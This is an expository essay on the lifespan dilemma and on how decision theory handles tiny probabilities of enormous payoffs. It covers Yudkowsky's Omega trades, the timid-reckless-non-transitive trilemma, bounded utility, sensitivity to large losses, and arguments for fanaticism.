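# The Lifespan Dilemma and the Weight of Extreme Outcomes in Decision Theory

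## The lifespan dilemma and the concepts behind it

The lifespan dilemma is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Someone who will probably live for a very long time receives a series of offers, each of which would enormously lengthen that life but slightly lower the chance of getting it. Each trade seems worth taking, yet a person who accepts them all exchanges a likely long life for almost certain death within the hour. The standard theory of rational choice ranks gambles by the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. It implies that anyone who sets no limit on how good a long life can be should accept every offer in some such series. Many people find that very hard to accept, but find it just as hard to say which offer they would refuse.

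### Yudkowsky's offer

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) named the puzzle in *The Lifespan Dilemma*, which he posted on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning. The reader starts with a 20% chance of dying in an hour and an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years, a number that takes ten billion zeros to write out. Omega, a stock character in such thought experiments who always keeps its promises, offers to replace the 80% chance with a 79.99992% chance of living 10^(10^(10^10)) years for one penny. The probability of survival drops by one part in a million, while the old lifespan becomes the number of zeros in the new one. The next trade works the same way but is free, and more follow.

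To rule out some easy ways of avoiding the dilemma, Yudkowsky assumes that memory and other physical resources never run out, and he lets anyone who finds "years" too vague over such stretches count computing operations instead. He also answers those who think that extra years matter less and less. Even if the worth of a life grows only with the logarithm of its length (roughly, the number of digits in that length), the first trade raises that logarithm from 10^10 to 10^(10^10).

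Ordinary notation soon gives out, so Yudkowsky writes 10^^n for a tower of n tens, which one works out from the top down. Thus 10^^2 is 10^10, or ten billion, and 10^^3 is 10^(10^10), the lifespan at the start. Each trade adds one ten to the tower. After n trades the chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.999999^n, and to find when it reaches 10^-1000 one takes logarithms:

n = (1000 × ln 10 + ln 0.8) / (−ln 0.999999) ≈ 2,302,360,798

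Yudkowsky gives the final offer as a 1 in 10^1000 chance of living 10^^(2,302,360,800) years. His probability is correct. His tower of exponents is one layer too short, because the first lifespan already had three tens in it, but this doesn't affect the argument.

The chance of survival falls very slowly at first, taking about 693,000 trades to halve, which is part of why a stopping point is so hard to name. Among the readers who commented on *The Lifespan Dilemma*, one expected to stop at a survival chance of around 79%, after some 12,600 trades, and another suggested 75%, after some 64,500. A third wanted to take the deals quickly, before Omega changed its mind. Another commenter asked the first reader why the line should fall at 78.5% and not a trillionth of a percentage point lower, given how much more life that would add. The reply was that everyone's preferences are arbitrary somewhere,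 which may be true but is uncomfortable to say about one's own survival.

In the story, the victim accepts every trade, sees the resulting gamble and complains. For another penny, Omega offers to exchange it for an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years. The victim pays and ends up with the original gamble, two cents poorer. This loss bears on whether such preferences leave a person open to exploitation.

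Omega then raises the lifespan to 10^^10 years for free, at the same 80%, and offers 10^^(10^^10) years, a tower whose height is itself a tower of ten tens. In exchange, the person pays another penny and gives up one part in ten billion of the survival probability, which leaves 79.999999992%. This reduction is a ten-thousandth of the one in the very first trade, and the trade adds far more years than all 2.3 billion earlier trades together. Anyone who accepted some of those earlier trades will struggle to explain why this offer is worse. But Omega means to repeat this offer as well, and can then move on to still faster-growing functions. Yudkowsky's point is that nobody can refuse the whole sequence without refusing some particular trade. He did not claim to know which one, and wrote that the dilemma confused him, although he thought other famous puzzles of this family had obvious answers.

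### The genie and the chain

The argument goes back at least to June 2000, when subscribers to the Extropians list, a mailing list for people interested in life extension and future technology, were discussing what an endless life would be worth. One subscriber, Hal Finney, had suggested that if life went on for ever and kept getting better, the prospect might have infinite value today and so justify any sacrifice. In *Value of Long Lives*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) worked out the conditions under which this would be true. People give less weight to years further off. If that weight shrinks exponentially while the value of a year grows exponentially at a faster rate, the total value of an endless future is infinite. Hanson doubted that this condition holds. Wealth had been growing at about the rate at which people plausibly discount the future, so the total would be infinite only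 for someone who valued double the income nearly twice as much. For someone with logarithmic utility, the discounting easily outweighs the growth in value.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, thought that infinite utility was impossible and proposed a thought experiment that anyone could use to find their own maximum utility. In *Re: Value of Long Lives* (Dai, 2000), a message to a mailing list, a genie offers to grant you one wish, which may contain infinitely many smaller wishes. You must first endure a year of torture, after which the wish has only a 1% chance of coming true. If you accept, the genie lowers the chance to 0.1%, and keeps lowering it until you refuse.

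Let life as it is have utility zero, the year of torture −T, and the best possible wish M. Accepting is worth p × M − T, where p is the chance that the wish comes true. This value is zero at the probability where a person starts to refuse, so M = T/p. Someone who starts to refuse at one chance in 10,000 values the best conceivable future at 10,000 times the badness of a year's torture, and no promise of anything better can raise that figure. Only a person who would accept at every probability above zero has no finite maximum.

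The next morning, in *Re: Value of Long Lives*, Hanson (2000) called this a better response than the one he had given. In another *Re: Value of Long Lives* (2000), the writer, apparently Finney, said he would refuse a year of torture even if the wish were certain. Under Dai's formula, this refusal implies that the best possible future is less good than a year of torture is bad, which is hard to believe of anyone. Finney wondered whether accepting might be rational and whether fear was blinding him. Hanson (2000) suggested in reply that Finney's preferences might simply differ between now and later.

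The exchange shows a weakness in the test. Dai's division yields a maximum utility only for people who already rank gambles by probability times utility. A refusal at one in a million might come from a ceiling on utility, but it might equally come from fear or from a habit of treating one in a million as zero. The same ambiguity affects the whole debate about the lifespan dilemma, because people who refuse the final gamble disagree about what the refusal shows.

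Dai later made a related argument against unbounded utility functions, which set no limit on how good a life can be. According to Yudkowsky, Dai pointed out that a person with such a utility function for lifespan must be willing to trade an 80% chance of some large number of years for a 1/(3^^^3) chance of a sufficiently longer life. The number 3^^^3 is an exponential tower of more than seven trillion threes. The trade is easy to decline when offered all at once, but Yudkowsky noticed that one can break it into small steps that each look attractive. Someone who finds each step attractive but declines the whole trade has conflicting preferences and has to give something up.

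### The devil at the deathbed

Philosophers now mostly discuss a simpler version of the dilemma, without the distracting towers of exponents. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) opens with a story in which you are about to die and God gives you a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket good for ten years that has a 0.999 probability of working, then offers a hundred years at 0.999^2, and so on. After an hour, you have made 50,000 trades.

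| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that it works | Years × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 0.990 | 9.9 × 10^9 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.368 | 3.7 × 10^999 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1.9 × 10^-22 | 1.9 × 10^49,978 |

The last ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night. According to *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an article on Utilitarianism.net, a person who stopped after ten trades would have had a more than 99% chance of ten billion happy years.

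This version has tidier numbers and starts from a certainty, so nobody can say that the victim was gambling with their life anyway. It also applies to other goods. The payoff could be the number of people a policy benefits, or the number of good lives that come into existence, and the devil can use any schedule of prizes and probabilities that makes each trade look attractive. Beckstead and Thomas call it unreasonably timid to turn down one of these deals and unreasonably reckless to take them all, and they prove that any way of ranking such gambles must be timid, reckless or inconsistent in a specific sense.

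### Prospects, utility and the axioms

A *prospect*, or gamble, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Nearly every prospect in the dilemma offers some payoff with probability p and otherwise nothing, where "nothing" means early death. When p is tiny and the payoff enormous, as on the devil's last ticket, the prospect is a *long shot*. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The *expected utility* of a prospect is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The last column of the table gives the expected utility of the devil's tickets for someone whose utility is the number of happy years. It rises by a factor of 9.99 at every trade, so this person never has a reason to stop trading.

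Why should anyone rank prospects that way? The best-known answer comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s derived the rule from four conditions on preferences:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better than the other or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
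- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

Independence is the least obvious of the four. Suppose a patient prefers surgery to a course of drugs, but a coin toss will decide whether the hospital can treat her. Independence requires her to still prefer "surgery if heads" to "drugs if heads", because she goes untreated if the coin lands tails, whichever plan she chose.

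Independence, which seems harmless, rules out one reason for stopping partway through the dilemma's trades. Suppose a person who was sure of living L years would give them up for a 99.9999% chance of living a longer span of M years. By independence, she must accept the same swap when her chance of L is only 80%, or one in a billion, because in the remaining cases she dies early whichever she picks. So if the LessWrong reader who meant to stop at 79% accepts independence, he cannot give the lower probability as his reason. His reason would have to concern the lifespans, for instance that they are by then so long that lengthening them further adds almost nothing.

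Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets all four conditions ranks prospects by expected utility on some scale, with only the zero point and the unit left to choose. Beckstead and Thomas describe two ways to understand the numbers on that scale. Some philosophers think there are prior facts about how much better one outcome is than another, and that the scale should match them. Others think "how much better" has no clear meaning until preferences between gambles supply one. This difference affects how a person can defend a scale. Those who believe in prior facts can ask whether a million years is nearly as good as a billion. For the others, being reluctant to gamble a million years for a billion is part of what it means for a million years to be nearly as good.

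The theorem does not determine the shape of the utility scale, at least for prospects with finitely many outcomes, and the dilemma depends on that shape. A utility function is *bounded* above if there is some number that no outcome's utility can exceed. For example, on a scale where L years have utility L/(L + 100), a hundred years score 0.5, nine hundred score 0.9, and no life, however long, scores 1. Someone with this scale accepts the devil's first five trades and refuses the sixth, because at 100,000 years she is already at 0.999 and the most she could still gain is too small to justify another 0.1% of risk. Both she and someone who values every year equally and takes all 50,000 trades satisfy all four conditions.

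The LessWrong wiki entry *Lifespan Dilemma*, by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, gives two ways to reject the final gamble: adopt a bounded utility function, or stop maximising expected utility. A utility function can also have a lower bound, which limits how bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas describe a reversed version of the puzzle in which the payoffs are years of suffering. Someone who wants to escape both versions by bounding utility needs a lower bound as well as an upper one.

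Other proposals work on the probabilities instead, and the notion of a *tail* helps in describing them. The tails of a prospect are its best or worst outcomes that together have only a small probability. The *typical range* is what remains after cutting a stated share of probability from the top and the bottom, here 1% from each. On the devil's early tickets, early death lies wholly in the bottom tail. From the eleventh trade on, its probability exceeds 1%, so it extends into the typical range. From the 4,603rd trade on, the long life has less than a 1% chance and lies wholly in the top tail, so the other 45,000 or so trades change only the outcomes in that tail.

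### Three neighbouring puzzles

In their wiki entry, steven0461 and Yudkowsky identify three related problems. In the St Petersburg game, a player wins 2^n units with probability 1/2^n for every positive whole number n, so the game has infinitely many possible payoffs and an infinite expected value, whereas each gamble in the lifespan dilemma has two outcomes and a finite expected value. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises something enormous and the victim has to guess how likely the stranger is to deliver, whereas Omega and the devil state every probability. The repugnant conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, is that a sufficiently large population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. It trades the number of lives against their quality and involves no gambling.

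Comparing the lifespan dilemma with Parfit's puzzle also shows why the dilemma is so hard to dismiss. Yudkowsky thought the repugnant conclusion got its apparent force from an ambiguity in "barely worth living". A life good enough that one should not end it may still not be good enough to create, and he argued that separating the two removes much of the repugnance. No comparable distinction answers the devil. As Beckstead and Thomas observe, the structure of well-being is mysterious, but that of probability is extremely well understood and contains no natural threshold between high and low at which a person might stop.

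## Why the trades add up, and for which utility functions

### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every ranking of prospects is timid, reckless or non-transitive. Their proof relies on the fact that enough small reductions will lower a probability from certainty to almost zero.

A ranking is *reckless* if, for any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, there is a finite payoff y so large that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for sure. Someone who is reckless about years of life would give up a guaranteed century for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite lifespan. A ranking is *non-transitive* if, for some options A, B and C, it places A above B and B above C but does not place A above C.

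Timidity is harder to define because it depends on what counts as a slight decrease in probability. Beckstead and Thomas use a "standard of closeness", a rule for which pairs of probabilities count as close. One standard might allow cuts of 0.1%, another only cuts of a billionth. A ranking is *timid* if, on every standard, however strict, there is some payoff x and some pair of close probabilities p > q such that no finite payoff with probability q is better than x with probability p. The agent then refuses the slightly lower probability no matter how large the finite payoff offered in return.

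Now take a ranking that is not timid. The proof has four steps.

1. On at least one standard of closeness, the ranking has no sticking point. For every payoff and every slight cut in its probability, some larger payoff makes the cut worth accepting.
2. Pick any sure payoff x0, however good, and any target probability p, however small. List some probabilities that descend from 1 to p, each close to the one before. With cuts of 0.1%, it takes 27,618 of them to get below one in a trillion.
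3. By step 1, some payoff x1 makes the first cut worth accepting, some payoff x2 then makes the next cut worth accepting, and so on down to a payoff xn with probability p.
4. If the ranking is transitive, xn with probability p is better than x0 for sure. Since x0 and p could have been anything, the ranking is reckless.

Of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, the argument uses only transitivity. Nobody escapes it merely by giving up expected utility.

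The chain in step 2 can pass any threshold, such as 0.5, even if the cuts have to get smaller as the probability nears it. Always halving the distance to 0.5 would give 1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, without ever reaching 0.5. But Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on any standard of closeness, the probabilities close to a given one include a whole interval around it. If the interval around 0.5 includes 0.501 and 0.499, the chain needs only nine halvings to get below 0.501, and can then step to 0.5 and from there to 0.499. The same reasoning works at every other threshold, because finitely many such intervals always cover the whole range from p to 1. Anyone who insists that the chain must stop at 0.5 is committed to timidity, because they have to say that, for some payoff, nothing could compensate for even the slightest drop below 0.5.

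Shrinking cuts matter to someone who hears only one series of offers. Towards the end of *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Omega promises to make each cut to the probability even smaller. If the cuts were a millionth of the current probability, then a ten-millionth, then a hundred-millionth and so on for ever, the person's chance of survival would fall from 80% to 79.99991% and no further. Such a series is worth accepting for anyone who wants a longer life. The problem arises when the cuts stay the same size or shrink too slowly for their total to stay small.

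### The test for a single trade

An agent who maximises expected utility cannot have non-transitive preferences, because she ranks prospects by a number and numbers are transitive. She must be timid or reckless, and her utility function settles which. Set the utility of dying within the hour at zero. If she has a chance p of her present lifespan and the trade multiplies that chance by q, she accepts when

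p × q × U(new) > p × U(old), or in other words U(new)/U(old) > 1/q.

Her current chance p drops out, as independence requires. For the devil's trades, 1/q is about 1.001, so the new life must be about 0.1% better than the old one. For Omega's trades, it needs to be only one part in a million better (ignoring the penny).

Suppose each trade multiplies her utility by the same factor r, so that utility grows exponentially with the number of trades. After n trades, her expected utility is (rq)^n times what it was at the start, while her chance of survival has been multiplied by q^n. If rq is greater than 1, her expected utility rises without limit as her chance of survival goes to zero. The huge payoffs make the trades look attractive, but the dilemma only requires r to exceed 1 by slightly more than the trade's risk.

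This condition is so weak that even a very cautious person can meet it. Suppose someone's utility for L happy years is L^0.001, and death has a utility of 0. A million years is then only 1.4% better for her than one year, and she would choose a sure year over a 98% chance of a million. But each of the devil's trades multiplies her utility by 10^0.001, or about 1.0023, which is more than the required 1.001, so she takes all 50,000. Her last ticket has a utility of 10^50 if it works and an expected utility of about 1.9 × 10^28, compared with 1 for the ticket she started with.

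Within expected utility theory, risk aversion means that each additional year adds less utility than the one before. Beckstead and Thomas point out that total utility can still rise without limit. Risk aversion therefore helps someone resist the trades only if the utility added by each year falls fast enough.

An endless series of offers also leaves this agent with no best plan. Wherever she stops, one more trade would have given her higher expected utility. But if she resolves never to stop, her chance of survival is zero, and so is the expected utility of her plan. If the series is finite, however long, her best plan is to accept every offer.

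### Utility functions that grow more slowly

Some unbounded utility functions do stop the trades, at least for a while. The table applies the test to several functions, one trade at a time. The trades here are Omega's 2.3 billion that each add one ten to the tower of exponents.

| Utility of L years | Trades on offer | Trades accepted | Final chance of the long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Devil's | All 50,000 | 1.9 × 10^-22 |
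| L^0.001 | Devil's | All 50,000 | 1.9 × 10^-22 |
| Logarithm of L | Devil's | About 1,000 | 37% |
| Logarithm of L | Omega's | All 2.3 billion | 10^-1000 |
| Height of the tower | Omega's | About 1,000,000 | 29% |
| L/(L + 100) | Devil's | 5 | 99.5% |
| L/(L + 100) | Omega's | None | 80% |

If utility is the base-10 logarithm of lifespan, the devil's nth ticket, which offers 10^n years, has a prize worth n units, and each trade raises the prize's utility by exactly one unit. Trading ticket n for ticket n + 1 raises expected utility when (n + 1)/n > 1/0.999, which is true as long as n is below 999. At n = 999 the agent is exactly indifferent, and she holds a 36.8% chance of 10^999 years.

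This calculation treats death as no worse than one year of life, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. If death takes an hour and she applies the logarithm to that hour too, every figure on her scale rises by about 3.9 and she stops after 996 trades. Where she sets the zero hardly matters, provided that death isn't instantaneous. The logarithm of zero years is minus infinity, so she would refuse any added risk of instant death, no matter what Omega offered.

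Someone offered Omega's trades might have a utility equal to the height of the tower, which is the number of times one must take the logarithm of her lifespan to bring it down to 1. It is hard to think of a natural reason to value life this way. A lifespan of 10^(10^10) years scores 3, and a trillion trillion years scores no more. Each trade adds one to the height, so she accepts until the height reaches 999,999, which takes 999,996 trades.

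Both of these agents stop with about 37% of the survival chance they started with, because each trade adds a constant amount to their utility. The agent trading with Omega started at 80%, so it stops at about 29%. If each trade multiplies the survival probability by 1 − 1/N, the agents stop after about N trades, when they have about N units of utility. For any large N, (1 − 1/N)^N is close to 1/e, or 0.368.

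Other stopping points are possible. If utility is the tower's height raised to some small power k, the agent stops when her chance of survival is about 0.8 × e^(−k). The LessWrong reader who expected to stop at 79% could justify that with k = 0.0126. He would stop at a life of roughly 10^^12,582 years, and he would have to believe that it is 11% better than the one he started with. That view is coherent, and its utility function is unbounded, but he probably didn't hold it before he heard the offer.

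### Who moves first

These stopping points depend on the offers. If the devil squares the number of years with each trade, so that the tickets run 10, 100, 10,000, 100 million and so on, the logarithm doubles every time, and the agent with logarithmic utility never stops. Much the same happens to an agent who measures utility by tower height. Omega's offer to replace 10^^10 years with 10^^(10^^10) raises the height from 10 to 10^^10 and reduces her probability of getting the years by only one part in ten billion. She accepts, and will keep accepting however many times Omega repeats the offer.

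This works against every unbounded utility function. Suppose each trade multiplies the agent's chance of survival by q, and let r be any number greater than 1/q. If her current lifespan is x, some longer lifespan has a utility greater than r × U(x), because U is unbounded. She accepts a trade for that lifespan, since the gain in utility outweighs the lower chance of survival. The same argument then applies to her new lifespan, so the trades can continue indefinitely.

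Conversely, for any fixed schedule of ever longer lifespans, some unbounded utility function assigns 1 to the first lifespan, 2 to the second, 3 to the third and so on. Someone with that function stops trading when her chance has fallen to 37% of its original value. So no single schedule defeats every unbounded function, but Omega can defeat any given one because in the story it chooses the schedule after the function is fixed.

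The busy beaver numbers, which measure the longest that programs of a given size can run before they halt, grow faster than any sequence a program could compute. If a person's utility rises by one each time her lifespan passes the next busy beaver number, no computable schedule of offers will keep her trading indefinitely. Omega can still find a long enough lifespan by offering "the busy beaver number for programs of size 10^n", which is a definite number of years even though no algorithm could compute it for every n. She might fairly ask how she can check that the new life is long enough to be worth the risk, but the dilemma avoids this problem of trust by assuming that Omega is reliable.

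This kind of agent does not need the offer broken into steps. Beckstead and Thomas show that an expected-value maximiser is reckless exactly when value has no upper bound. If value is unbounded, then for any sure payoff x and nonzero probability p, some payoff is more than 1/p times as valuable as x, so a chance p of that payoff is better than x for sure. This generalises Wei Dai's original argument.

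### How much a limit protects

Suppose now that the agent's utility has an upper bound B. She starts with a chance p0 of a lifespan x0. Every trade she accepts raises her expected utility, so at any later stage, when she has a chance p of a lifespan x, p × U(x) is at least p0 × U(x0). But U(x) cannot be more than B. It follows that

p ≥ p0 × U(x0)/B.

Her chance of survival can never fall below this floor, whatever the offers are and however many of them she hears.

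The bound protects her much less if she starts with a short life than if she starts with one she already considers nearly as good as a life could be. If her utility is L/(L + 100), its upper bound is 1 and one sure year gives her a utility of 1/101, so starting from that year, her floor is just under 1%. The devil's schedule never brings her near that floor, but he could get her close to it by offering a 1% chance of a million years, which she prefers to the sure year. In Yudkowsky's version, she starts with a life so close to the upper bound that she would refuse even the first trade.

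The size of the bound matters as well. If someone thinks the best possible life would be a thousand times as good as one of 10^(10^10) years, Omega's trades could reduce her chance of survival from 80% to as little as 0.08%. To be certain that it would never fall below 50%, she would have to consider the 10^(10^10)-year life at least 62.5% as good as the best possible one.

An agent with bounded utility is also timid in the trilemma's sense. Once the utility of her present life is at least q × B, no lifespan will persuade her to multiply her chances by q. In the devil's trades, she reaches this point when her utility is within 0.1% of the upper bound. If q is closer to 1, she reaches it at a utility closer to the bound. Bounded utility stops the trades, but this doesn't show that it is a reasonable way to value life.

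### Exponential utility and large losses

Economists use "exponential utility" to mean the function u(x) = −e^(−ax), where a is a positive number that measures risk aversion. This is different from utility that grows exponentially with each trade. The function is bounded above, because it approaches zero as x rises but never reaches it, and unbounded below, because it decreases without limit as x falls.

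Adding 1 to this function doesn't change the agent's preferences and makes the utility of x = 0 zero. If x is the number of happy years and a is 0.01, her choices look sensible so far. She accepts the devil's first three trades and then keeps a 99.7% chance of a thousand years, because the utility of a thousand years is already within 0.005% of the upper limit.

Losses are another matter. Suppose that she faces a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 3,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Economists measure her attitude to such a risk by its *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount that she considers exactly as good as the gamble. To find it, one averages e^(−ax) over the outcomes and converts the result back to the original scale:

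sure loss = (1/0.01) × ln(0.999999999 + 10^-9 × e^30) ≈ 928.

She would accept a sure loss of about 928 to avoid the risk, although the expected loss is three millionths. The following figures are for other losses, with the same a and the same one-in-a-billion probability.

| Possible loss | Expected loss | Sure loss she would accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.002 |
| 2,000 | 0.000002 | 40 |
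| 3,000 | 0.000003 | 928 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 7,928 |

Once the possible loss L is large, the sure loss is very nearly L − ln(1/p)/a. The small probability takes a fixed amount off L, here about 2,072, and she treats every unit of loss beyond that as if it were certain.

Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, studied this domination by the loss tail in general. They call a way of evaluating gambles sensitive to large losses if every gamble with some chance of a loss becomes unacceptable when all its payoffs are multiplied by a large enough number. In one of their examples, an agent with a = 1 has an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 1/3. She accepts because her expected utility is about 0.12. Doubling both stakes lowers it to about −0.04, so she refuses.

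For a utility function with u(0) = 0 that is concave for gains, they proved that expected utility has this sensitivity exactly when the ratio u(−x)/u(x) goes to minus infinity as x grows. This means that the disutility of a loss must become arbitrarily many times larger than the utility of an equal gain as the amounts increase. Exponential utility meets this condition because the utility of gains is bounded while the disutility of losses grows exponentially. Linear utility does not, because the ratio is always −1, so someone who accepts a gamble at one scale accepts it at every scale.

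Another of their theorems explains the pattern in the table. For a class of risk measures that includes the exponential certainty equivalent, sensitivity to large losses means that as the stakes grow, the risk per unit of stake approaches the worst possible loss. The probability of that loss doesn't affect the limit, as long as it is above zero. Raising the agent's risk aversion has a similar effect, because a and x enter the formula only as a product. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) describes an agent in the limit of extreme risk aversion as treating all gains alike and tolerating no losses.

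Engineers sometimes want rare, extreme outcomes to weigh heavily in a decision. *Risk-Averse Lander Site Selection under Altitude-Limited Information* (2026) scores policies for choosing a landing site by the exponential certainty equivalent of many simulated runs, so that rare but severe failures lower the score considerably. Unlike the payoffs in the lifespan dilemma, however, the possible losses from a landing are limited.

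The consequences are worse in the reversed dilemma, where the payoffs are years of suffering. An expected-utility maximiser whose utility has no lower bound would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of sufficiently more. Beckstead and Thomas call this being negatively reckless. With exponential utility and a = 0.01, she would accept about 7,928 years of certain suffering to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of 10,000 years. If her utility instead fell in proportion to the years of suffering, she would accept about five minutes.

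Putting a lower bound on utility removes this result, but the function must then flatten for large losses as well as large gains, which makes the agent risk-seeking about very bad outcomes. She also loses the sensitivity that Herdegen and colleagues describe. If her utility runs from −1 to +1, the expected utility of a gamble with a 60% chance of an enormous gain and a 40% chance of an equally enormous loss stays at about 0.2 however high the stakes go.

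## The case for accepting every trade

A limit on utility stops the trades, but so far the only reason to want one is that the last gamble looks terrible. Defenders of recklessness think people should trust that impression less than the reasoning that leads to the gamble.

Few people have defended the view outright. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) names Blaise Pascal, Derek Parfit and Alan Hájek, and adds that they mostly accepted such verdicts because expected value theory, which leaves no room for risk aversion, requires them. Wilkinson looked for reasons that would persuade someone who rejects the theory. Tarsney's monograph *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) lists Wilkinson, Zachary Goodsell (2024) and Kacper Kowalczyk among the recent defenders of recklessness or closely related views. They all call recklessness "fanaticism".

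In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets, which would certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on speculative research that has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10^100, of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the far future. A large enough finite number of lives would raise the same problem. Wilkinson admits that his intuition is firmly against the research, but he argues that rejecting it on principle has worse consequences than accepting it.

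### Minimal trade-offs

Wilkinson's first argument, which he credits to Beckstead, is a close relative of the proof behind the trilemma.

1. Minimal trade-offs: there is some fraction r, less than 1, such that for any payoff v and any probability p, a large enough payoff with probability r × p is better than v with probability p.
2. Betterness is transitive.
3. Therefore, the correct ranking of prospects is reckless.

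As in that proof, the small cuts in probability add up to an enormous one. Anyone who thinks a particular r cuts the probability too much can choose one closer to 1, which only makes the chain longer.

Most opponents deny the first premise. Anyone whose utility is bounded must, because bounded utility makes a person timid. People who treat probabilities below a threshold as zero think no payoff justifies letting the probability fall below it, and people who ignore the tails of a prospect have a similar cutoff. The philosopher Larry Temkin instead denies the second premise, transitivity. Wilkinson replies that the best arguments against transitivity assume several kinds of moral value, whereas his argument needs only one. The devil's trades also involve only one good, happy years.

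Wilkinson concedes that an opponent might reasonably give up the first premise. Timidity is a little odd, but perhaps less odd than recklessness. Tarsney thinks the argument mainly weakens the presumption against recklessness, since people who avoid recklessness must also accept something counterintuitive. That seems right, but it still leaves two conflicting intuitions.

Wilkinson relies more on the argument that people who reject recklessness must let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2024), Wilkinson accepted Jeffrey Russell's proof that one version of this argument has contradictory premises, and rebuilt the argument on a weaker premise.

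### Whether values are up for grabs

Another argument for accepting the devil's trades, set out by Tarsney, starts from the value of a year of life. Suppose the value of a happy year depends on how happy it is, not on how many years came before. Then N years are N times as good as one, and a chance p of N years is N times as good as a chance p of one year. However small p is, a chance p of one more year is surely worth some tiny price. So for any finite price, there is some number of years large enough that you should pay that price for a chance p of getting them. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of one year is worth a hundredth of a cent, the same chance of ten billion years is worth a million dollars.

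The argument is weak where it moves from the value of years to the value of chances of years. A risk-averse person can agree that every year is equally good and still deny that a tiny chance of N years is N times as good as the same chance of one year. She can instead say that later years add less value, as the bounded scale L/(L + 100) implies.

Yudkowsky rejects this second reply because, in his phrase, the utility function is "not up for grabs". People can use a theory of rational choice to work out how to get what they value, but not to decide what to value. If a woman wants more life without limit, learning that Omega can exploit this wish gives her no reason to want less. She might change her decision rule, but she shouldn't change her values to avoid the puzzle.

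Wei Dai objects that a reductio can be a reason to revise what one values. This is a good objection, because people work out what they value partly from their reactions to particular cases, including horror at the last gamble. "I want more life without limit" is a generalisation from ordinary lifespans, and it may not hold for lifespans that take a tower of exponents to write down. The objection is strongest for those who think that "how much better" has no meaning apart from preferences between gambles. On their view, a woman who refuses every chance of a longer life below some probability has shown that her utility is bounded, if she maximises expected utility at all.

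### Acts that affect very many people

The claim that each additional unit adds less value is harder to defend when the units are people. The millionth person saved from drowning would have lost as much by dying as the first. Kowalczyk builds an argument on this fact in *Saving Fanaticism*. In the paper's example, a volcano threatens two islands, one with a single inhabitant and the other with four. The captain of the only rescue boat is certain to reach the first island if he tries but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the second, and there is no time to try both.

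Suppose the captain doesn't know who is on which island, and that every arrangement of the five people is equally likely. If the boat goes to the small island, each person has a 1/5 chance of being saved. If it heads for the large one, each person has a 4/5 chance of being there and the boat has a 1/3 chance of reaching it, so each has a 4/15 chance of being saved. All five are better off if the boat tries for the large island, so that is the better choice. Now suppose the captain finds the address book. He learns who would be saved, but the number of people each choice could save and the probability of saving them are the same as before. If it doesn't matter who is saved, the large island is still the better choice.

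The same reasoning works for any numbers. If there are n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching the large one, each person's chance of rescue is n/(n + m) if the boat goes to the small island and p × m/(n + m) if it tries for the large one. Trying for the large island is therefore better whenever p × m is greater than n, however small p is. Kowalczyk assumes that a greater chance of rescue for everyone is better, that it doesn't matter who is saved, that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every possible state, and that betterness is transitive. Each person compares a larger and a smaller chance of the same benefit, so nobody has to weigh the size of a benefit against its probability. Even someone who ignores tiny probabilities in her own life could agree that the larger chance is better for her.

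Tarsney thinks the most compelling argument for recklessness is a more general one of this kind. Its central premise, which he calls Anteriority, is that two prospects are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of the same lives. The argument starts with a good outcome that one could have for certain and a worse one. It assumes that adding enough happy people to the worse outcome would make it better than the good one. A group here means that many people. The table shows two lotteries with four equally likely tickets, in which different groups are added to the worse outcome.

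| Ticket drawn | Spread lottery | Concentrated lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group 1 exists | All four groups exist |
| 2 | Group 2 exists | No group exists |
| 3 | Group 3 exists | No group exists |
| 4 | Group 4 exists | No group exists |

Every ticket in the spread lottery leads to something better than the sure good outcome, so the spread lottery is better than that outcome. Each possible person has a one-in-four chance of existing in each lottery, so by Anteriority the spread and concentrated lotteries are equally good. By transitivity, the concentrated lottery is also better than the sure good outcome, although it has a three-in-four chance of ending in the worse outcome. The same argument applies with a trillion tickets and a trillion groups, where the concentrated lottery has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of avoiding the worse outcome.

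Tarsney rejects Anteriority, for reasons he admits are somewhat idiosyncratic. Applying it requires identifying the same person across possible outcomes, including people who exist in only some of them. He doubts that any way of doing this is more than a human convention, and so doubts that it can matter morally. He thinks one should first evaluate each outcome as a whole, then compare prospects by the values and probabilities of their outcomes.

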